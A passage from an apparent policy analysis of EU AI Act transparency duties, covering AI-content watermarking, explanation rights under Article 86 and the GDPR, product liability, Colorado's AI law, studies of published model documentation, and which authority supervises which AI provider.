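The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted, came out in June 2026. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. It has one section on marking and detection by providers and another on deployers' labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Search Engine Journal, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the section for providers.

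Signatories can combine several kinds of marking. Anthropic, for example, puts watermarks in text and C2PA metadata in files. These fail in different ways. A watermark stays with text when someone copies and pastes it, while metadata stays behind in the file but clearly identifies the file's origin unless someone removes it.

Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission now assesses whether such a code is adequate instead of approving it, and signatories can then use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that the Commission and the AI Board have found this code adequate.

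Signing the Code has practical advantages. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory does what the Code requires, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission expects it to compare its measures with the Code's and to receive more requests for information than a signatory would.

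The Code gives signatories limited protection. It covers only Article 50(2) and (4) and the related rules on how to present the information, so signing it does not help a provider whose chatbot lacks a notice or a museum that lacks a required sign. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the benefit for that part. The guidelines call adherence a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, which is too strong, because codes give no presumption of conformity. An authority could still find that a signatory's watermark is not robust enough for Article 50(2), which requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. If most marks disappear after light editing, compliance will depend largely on whether more robust marks are technically feasible.

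### What companies had done by 2 December 2026

The deadline for older generative systems passed on 2 December. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken different routes to it:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text that carries a watermark | Output of 19 listed models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; optional for business customers that build on its models |
| Who can check text | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers | Researchers first |
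| Who can check other content | Anyone, for files with Claude's metadata | Anyone, for images and audio |

OpenAI's column draws on the company's own account, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and on Abu-Fadel (2026), *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. OpenAI announced its watermarking plan on 5 October and called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". According to Search Engine Journal, it had dropped an earlier plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the product less. This is a good argument for a legal duty, because a company that marked its text voluntarily would risk losing customers to one that did not.

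Both approaches leave gaps. On six of Anthropic's older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI's watermark is optional, so companies like the Lyon firm decide whether to use it. If the firm's chatbot uses an OpenAI model to write to applicants, the firm is the provider of that system and has to switch the watermark on or comply another way.

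The larger problem is that neither company's text detector is open to the public, although the guidelines require providers to make a means of detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, formerly of OpenAI, as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

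Public detectors call for caution because anyone could use one to edit a text until the mark disappeared, or to learn to forge the mark on someone else's writing. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking found existing techniques promising. It treats resistance to forgery as part of a mark's reliability and easy verification as a separate requirement, but a public detector makes it harder to satisfy both.

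Anthropic describes its restricted access as consistent with the Code. If so, the Commission has accepted a code that requires less than the Commission's own guidelines, and the authorities will have to decide which to follow. For now, readers can often check a suspect picture themselves, but they have to ask a journalist or researcher with access to check an article.

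## Explanation rights, product liability and other related laws

A notice that a chatbot is an AI system does not explain why the supermarket chain turned down the applicant ranked 212th. The AI Act will eventually give her the right to be told that the chain uses the ranking tool and to have the chain's decision explained. For now, she has to rely mainly on data protection law.

### What deployers must tell workers and applicants

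Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the supermarket chain bought software that assigned tasks to its staff based on their past behaviour, it would have to tell them before switching the software on.

The paragraph does not require the chain to consult anyone, but other laws may, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* confirms that the AI Act leaves those duties in place. Article 2(11), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers.

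A job applicant is not yet a worker, so she depends on Article 26(11). This paragraph requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Recital 93 recommends that deployers also mention the system's intended purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Neither paragraph 7 nor paragraph 11 requires deployers to disclose known weaknesses, so one sentence in the job advertisement might be enough to comply.

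Paragraph 11 also does not specify when the notice must be given. The chain could arguably put it in the rejection email, when it is too late for the applicant to rewrite dates that the tool might misread. For hiring tools, both paragraphs apply from 2 December 2027.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if:

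- the deployer made a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the person's own view, so the applicant does not have to prove discrimination before she asks. She can ask even if a recruiter made the final decision.

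The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The chain might tell the applicant that the tool ranked 480 people, that a recruiter read only the top 50 applications, and that a four-year career gap lowered her score. It would not have to tell her how often the tool wrongly rejects people with career gaps.

If the tool produces only a score, the chain can explain how it used the score but may not know what lowered it. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. If an applicant asks after a year, the chain may have lawfully deleted the logs.

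### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. It lies outside the sections that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and the legislators could have added it but did not. An applicant could also argue that Annex III is simply a list, and that anyone can already see that hiring tools are on it.

The supermarket chain has a better argument, which works whether or not its tool already counts as high-risk. If the tool does not yet count as high-risk, because the classification rule in Article 6 has not started to apply, Article 86 does not cover it. If it does, the chain can rely on Article 111(2), as amended in the Official Journal of the European Union, which exempts systems on the market before December 2027 and therefore every tool in use today.

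This argument may be too broad, because a literal reading of Article 111(2) would also exempt the same companies from Article 50. They could then use a chatbot to interview applicants without telling them that it is an AI system. The legislators can hardly have intended that, so a court might limit the exemption to the high-risk rules. But Article 86 would probably still fall within the exemption, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Most likely, then, nobody can enforce Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

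The exemption may matter even more after that date. Applicants ranked by an older tool in 2035 might still have no right under Article 86 if the tool's design has not changed significantly.

### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

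For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required an explanation in practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

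In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received indicated that she had very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

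CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert concluded that she should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required.

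The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

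The Court held that a company cannot refuse access simply by invoking a trade secret, and that national law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This also allows someone independent to check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not have done alone.

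### What the GDPR adds to Article 86

The main limit on the GDPR right is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, loosened this limit. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

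This could help the applicant ranked 212th. If the recruiter read only the top 50 applications, nobody considered hers, and the chain drew strongly on the ranking to reject her. The chain could reply that a person chose the cut-off, but that person made no judgement about her. She therefore has a good case for an explanation under the GDPR today. An applicant ranked 30th, whose CV the recruiter read and rejected, has a much weaker case.

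| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including some scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
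| Error rates and general weaknesses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Practical effect | Already applies | Probably none before 2 December 2027 |

Article 86(3) limits the new right to an explanation to cases in which EU law does not already provide one, so it will mainly matter for decisions such as the rejection of the applicant ranked 30th. Credit also has its own rules. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the explanation rights in the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive are similar.

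*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's standard should also apply to Article 86. BEUC reasons that the Court defined the GDPR right by its purpose, letting people contest a decision. Because the AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, BEUC argues that an explanation should give them enough information to recognise a breach. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

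The argument from purpose is persuasive, but BEUC takes it too far in suggesting that an explanation could reveal biased data or poor validation. Article 86 covers the role of the system and the main elements of one decision, and the deployer may know nothing about the training data. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on this. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but does not name Article 86.

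An explanation of a single decision can still expose a limitation. Suppose the language model inside the hiring tool drops dates written in the Islamic calendar from an applicant's CV. If the chain tells her that a career gap from 2019 to 2023 lowered her score, she will see the mistake, because she worked in a shop throughout those years. She will not learn that the same fault affects other applicants, but the chain could find out from her complaint.

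### Explanation Cards

The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that such explanations can be correct and still mislead.

They give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and applies for a loan. The bank rejects her and tells her that she would have succeeded with $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, which is sensible only if certain assumptions hold:

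- **Monotonicity:** having more than $14,000 would also be enough.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice still works after small changes in other data, such as her age.

She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that the same advice would work for people like her.

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for an applicant with data *x*, and suppose the bank lends when the score is at least *t*. The counterfactual guarantees only that *f* ≥ *t* at one point, her current data with a balance of $14,000. Monotonicity requires *f* ≥ *t* at every higher balance as well. Stability of the counterfactual requires *f* ≥ *t* throughout a range of values around the point. A complex model may have neither property. It might approve her at $14,000 but reject her at $16,000, or reject her at $14,000 when she is 34, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

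Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "explanation card" stating which conclusions are safe to draw. In their example, which uses a model trained on old German credit data, an applicant is advised to open a savings account and save 100 Deutsche Mark. According to the card, the advice holds as long as savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might.

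That model is a simple decision tree, so the range in which the advice holds is fairly easy to find. For a more complex model, the range could be hard to calculate or so narrow that the advice is useless. The card would at least show that the range is narrow. However, its guarantees apply to one version of the model, and the bank may have retrained the model by the time the applicant has saved the money. The card also does not show whether the original decision was fair or accurate.

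Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each piece of input data influenced the result. They argue that cards, which no EU law requires, could help companies meet some of the AI Act's transparency duties.

### Product liability for software

An explanation can help someone contest a decision, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is meant to compensate people for injuries. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Because it is a directive, member states have to write it into national law.

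Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property or loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not count by themselves, so the applicant ranked 212th cannot use the directive to claim for the job she missed.

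Suppose instead that a company sells people with diabetes an app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. The app sometimes recommends too much after hard exercise. A user goes for a long run, injects the recommended dose and ends up in hospital.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A product that works as designed can therefore be defective because its instructions omit a danger.

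The user probably cannot show how the app calculated the dose. Under Article 9, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees the documents. An injured person could obtain test logs and signed test reports this way, even though the AI Act does not entitle customers to see them.

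Article 10 adds several rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the app, a claimant could argue that Article 13 is such a requirement and that an incomplete warning triggers the presumption, though no court has yet decided this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

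### Whether a stated limitation protects the manufacturer

According to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The effect of a warning depends on what it says and on what else the manufacturer could have done.

A manual that said only that "results may vary" would hardly help the company, because a runner could not have acted on it. The vague wording would look even worse if the test reports showed that the company had measured overdoses after exercise.

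Now suppose the manual said that the dose could be too high for six hours after hard exercise, and told users to enter any exercise before requesting a dose. This would help the company more, because it would change what users could reasonably expect, and if the runner had ignored the instruction, the court could reduce the compensation because of the runner's own fault. But people with diabetes do exercise, and some will forget to enter it. If the app could have asked about exercise each time, the precise warning would help the claimant, as evidence that the company knew of the danger and didn't make an obvious fix.

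The company gains little by not looking for weaknesses. Article 11 provides a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This refers to knowledge in general, not to what the company knew, so the company could not use the defence if it failed to run an ordinary test that would have revealed the overdoses. Fear of disclosure may still tempt engineers to write less in their reports, although a missing file could lead a court to presume a defect.

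A specific warning therefore protects a manufacturer best when the danger is hard to remove and users can realistically follow the advice. This fits Article 9 of the AI Act, which also puts design before warnings.

### Medical devices

The insulin app would also be a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which already requires much of this, so patients do not have to wait until August 2028 for a manual that describes the app's dangers. Manufacturers must reduce risks through safe design as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give users safety information. They must also tell users about residual risks, which are those that remain after these measures, and Annex I requires them to present these as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings.

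The new Article 2(13) of the AI Act lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with product law like this. These can include duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

The general duty to warn about residual risks is an obvious candidate for relaxation. Accuracy for specific groups is a harder case. If a skin-cancer app is less accurate on dark skin, the medical device rules may treat this as a question of performance and safety. The AI Act expressly mentions performance for particular groups and risks to fundamental rights. If the Commission relaxed Article 13 as a whole because both laws require a manual, the manual could omit this more specific information.

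Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to the Commission's rules. Rules adopted on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, would therefore take effect in early November, about nine months before the high-risk duties for medical devices begin. Article 86 will not help most patients, because it covers the uses listed in Annex III, not products regulated under Annex I.

### Colorado's duty to disclose "known limitations"

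The US state of Colorado has passed a law that explicitly requires developers to disclose limitations. Its first AI statute, signed in May 2024, never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed it from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

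The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could also delay it.

The law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers must describe the technology's "known limitations", including known risks and circumstances in which deployers should not use it.

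| | Colorado | EU AI Act, for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations the developer must describe | Known ones | Known and foreseeable circumstances that reduce accuracy or create risks |
| Accuracy figures | Not expressly required | Tested level and metrics |
| New limitations after the sale | Notice to each deployer within a reasonable time | No express duty to send revised instructions |
| What a human reviewer must know | The output's "material limitations" and the main factors behind it | The system's relevant capacities and limitations |
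| Explanation after a rejection | Automatic, within 30 days | On request |
| Planned start | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Colorado's wording is easier to understand but less demanding. A developer that never tested translated CVs would have no "known" limitation to report, while the EU rule on risks also covers foreseeable problems. The EU also requires accuracy figures. Colorado does better on updates, because its law would clearly require the Lyon company to tell every customer covered by state law if it discovered a fault after the sale.

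Colorado also defines human review more strictly in some respects. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But a rejected applicant can demand this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives employers considerable room to refuse. The explanation after a rejection must describe the technology's role in plain language, but it does not have to include the technology's known limitations.

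General chatbots fall outside the Colorado law only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and a usage policy also forbids such use. A company whose policy banned CV screening while its advertising promoted it would not qualify for this exclusion. The result would be the same in the EU under the Commission's draft guidelines.

The law also gives developers a reason to state precisely what their products are for. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a developer is liable only where the deployer used the technology for its intended purpose. A developer that documents its tool as suitable only for CVs in English would have a defence if an employer used it on CVs in Spanish, and the employer would be responsible for the result.

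## How much published documentation says about limits

Documentation duties help only if developers write something useful and someone acts on it. Most studies of published documentation so far count whether a model's page has a section on limitations. A few look at how detailed the section is, and there is very little evidence on whether readers then use the system differently. These results are easy to overinterpret, because a "Limitations" section may contain nothing but "results may vary", and users may ignore even a specific and accurate one.

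These studies also rely on public documents, while the AI Act mostly requires files for authorities and information for business customers. A low score therefore does not prove that a company has broken the law.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public library of AI models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked at how the site's users refer to the Act. They collected records of every public model, dataset and demo application created there up to 2 September 2026. These included about 4.2 million "cards" (the pages that describe each item), a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (the notes developers write when they change a file).

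They searched for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA", which produced 3,332 matches. Two people sorted the matches independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). More than half were irrelevant or not in English. Many of these came from projects on Arosi, a language whose standard code is "aia". That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits, so about one card in 3,000 mentions the Act.

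Of those cards, 1,128 (81%) contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners say they comply, while others pass the responsibility to users in the EU. The provisions cited include Article 5 on prohibited practices, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 50 on notices and labels, and Article 53 on general-purpose models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not count how often each was cited. Their list does not include Article 13 on instructions for use, but it is incomplete.

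The study's cut-off date was chosen to give developers a month to react after 2 August, when Article 50 and the fines for general-purpose model providers took effect. But the study is a single snapshot with no earlier count for comparison, so it cannot show whether anything changed. It contains a few examples of developers reacting to the law. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had retired both models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

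The count is weak evidence of how much the cards disclose about limitations. A card can describe every known failure without naming the Act, and Article 53 does not require developers to cite it. Many models on the site also fall outside the documentation duties because they are not general-purpose or qualify for the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that failing to mention the Act does not imply non-compliance, yet conclude that compliance documentation on the site is insufficient. That may be true, but to show it they would have to read the cards that never mention the Act.

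Their examples of confusion are more convincing. One owner claimed that a model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. That figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not from the Act. Users are also unreliable monitors. Of the 41 discussions, 15 alleged a violation, but one user opened ten of them, and others reported that user for spam in three.

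### How many models have a limitations section

In the best-known count, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a limitations section in 17.4% of the cards and a training section in 74.3%.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) published a newer count in July in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its developer has disclosed about it. The researchers used an open-source tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models, and the tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of them.

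| | Liang and colleagues | Erfan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data from | October 2022 | 2026 |
| Sample | 32,111 models with a card | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads |
| Method | Keyword search for the section | Automatic extraction into standard fields |
| Limitations found | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| Best-documented group | 39% of the 100 most downloaded | 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset |

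The two percentages are not comparable, so they don't show whether documentation improved over the four years. The older one excludes models without a card, and the newer one excludes models that hardly anyone downloads.

The newer figure may also be too low. The tool found no performance metrics or statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Liang and colleagues had found evaluation sections on 15.4% of cards, many with scores. The tool probably failed to extract this information, and it may have missed some limitations too. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

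Dataset documentation seems to cover limitations less often. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations.

### What the sections contain

Documentation can include a section that contains no useful information. Erfan and colleagues found that nearly every model had something entered under "description", but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text. They did not run the same check on the limitations field.

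Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in limitations sections by topic. About 30% of the sections discussed limitations of the data and 27% those of the model. Some points were specific, such as a warning that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of a text. Others could apply to almost any model, such as the statement that the training data may contain "all sorts of biases". Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model was not meant for production use. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but customers can't learn from it where the model fails.

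*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that developers frequently mentioned limitations but rarely described them in any depth. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. The frequent mentions of limitations fit poorly with the 17% in the larger studies. The small sample may have contained better cards, or the method may have counted passing mentions that a search for a dedicated section would miss.

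None of these studies tested whether the stated limitations were true. That would mean running each model and comparing the results with its card, which is slow even for 100 models. A model card that lists a minor weakness but omits a serious one would still count as having a limitations section.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The largest developers usually publish much more than a model card. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored them since 2023 on 100 items, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), assessed 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then dispute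 its score or disclose more.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Amazon scored 39, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each. Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14.

The fall does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they had published, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". Companies also cooperated less, and the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency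 Index* (2025). But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, whose total score remained among the highest, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Limitations used to have their own category in the index. The 2025 edition merged them into "risks", which has five items. They cover whether a company:

- lists the risks it considered;
- publishes a risk evaluation when it releases the model;
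- publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat that evaluation;
- names the outsiders who tested the model before release;
- names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks.

The companies met 32% of these items on average:

| Risk items met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 5 | IBM |
| 3 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 2 | Amazon, Writer |
| 1 | DeepSeek, Google, Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

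Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published a risk evaluation at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. That explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it.

As with the Article 55 evaluations, a developer could meet all five items by testing for cyberattacks and weapons, without mentioning an everyday fault such as dropped Islamic dates.

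The index also cannot show whether companies comply with Article 53. It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before the duty took effect that August, and models from that period have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

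Public buyers have also started to use the Code to assess documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public authorities, does so with a matrix derived from the Code. If the matrix follows the Code's Model Documentation Form, which has no field for known failures, a developer could do well without disclosing any.

### Audits of medical AI

Medical products give better evidence about high-risk documentation, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to warn users about residual risks. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology, all in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. The researchers searched the vendors' websites, scientific publications and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. They answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for available information and half a point for partly available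 information.

The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Warnings about using the products on different groups of patients or in different medical settings were rare. A hospital could hardly have learned from public sources whether a product worked less well on older patients. However, the total score also covers subjects such as consent and data protection, so 29.1% does not measure how well the manufacturers described limitations.

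The audit also does not show that hospitals lacked the information. Manufacturers give their customers instructions that they do not have to publish online, and they keep the technical file for authorities and notified bodies. EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implantable and class III devices, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains, so most AI devices do not have one. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* also had to rely on vendors' own reports and public material to compare products, and it describes EUDAMED as not yet filled. A manufacturer could therefore score 10% in such an audit even if its technical file is complete.

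That paper recommends a public database like the one in the United States. This would help, but its usefulness would depend on how informative the documents in it are. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Detailed performance results were reported for 46.1% of them, and data on race or ethnicity for 3.6%. Without such data, nobody outside the company can check whether a device works equally well for different groups.

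Researchers should be able to run a similar audit of hiring tools after December 2027, when providers have to add their instructions for use to the EU's database of high-risk systems. They could compare the declared accuracy of competing tools, or count how many manuals mention career gaps. Tools already on the market before then would be missing.

### Whether readers act on a stated limitation

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the effects of documentation. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared their downloads with those of similar models, from three weeks before the cards were added to three weeks after. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference, though the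 researchers note that Thanksgiving fell in the period after they added those cards.

Downloads are the wrong measure of how well a model card documents limitations, because a good warning should sometimes lead people to choose a different model. The experiment also did not record whether anyone who downloaded a model avoided the uses its card advised against.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) examines more directly how people respond to AI disclaimers, and argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence. Its 52 participants, most of them young, highly educated and technically literate, rated their trust, how correct the output seemed and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The study did not check whether they had noticed or read the disclaimer, so it cannot show whether an ineffective one needs a better position on the screen or different wording. People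 are also poor judges of what influences them, and their trust ratings do not show what they would decide to do with the output.

The warning given to professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment had no detectable effect on their decisions. It was about discrimination in general and did not include an error rate or identify which applicants the AI was likely to misjudge.

The experiment most relevant to Article 13 would compare a vague statement with a specific one. Researchers could give two groups of recruiters the same screening tool and the same wrongly rejected applicant with a long career gap. One group would read the vague warning about "some users", and the other would read the specific one about career gaps, with its error rates. The researchers would then compare the share of recruiters in each group who reversed the rejection. If the specific statement raised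 that share from 40% to 60%, they would need about 97 recruiters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also include applicants whom the tool had rightly rejected, to count how often recruiters reversed a correct decision.

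## Who enforces the documentation duties, and with what powers

Only an authority can order a company to add a missing warning to its manual. Which authority can do so depends on who built the AI system and whose model it runs on.

### Which authority supervises which company

Article 88, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75, and the new text in the Official Journal of the European Union also makes the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems.

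| What the company provides | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built on a model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system for the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Any other system | National market surveillance authority |

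National authorities still supervise some AI systems even if the same group built both the model and the system. These include systems related to Annex I products, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. National authorities also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The Lyon company licensed its language model from another developer, so a French authority will supervise its hiring tool, while the AI Office supervises that developer. If the developer bought the Lyon company, the AI Office would also take over supervision of the unchanged hiring tool. The supermarket chain would stay under national supervision in both cases, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

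Several authorities can therefore investigate the same defect. If the model drops dates in the Islamic calendar, the AI Office would examine what the developer told the Lyon company, and national authorities would examine what the Lyon company told the chain and how the chain used the tool. A national authority that suspects a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to act. The national authority must give its reasons, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

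Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary. They can still ask the company directly where other laws give them that power.

### A case from complaint to withdrawal

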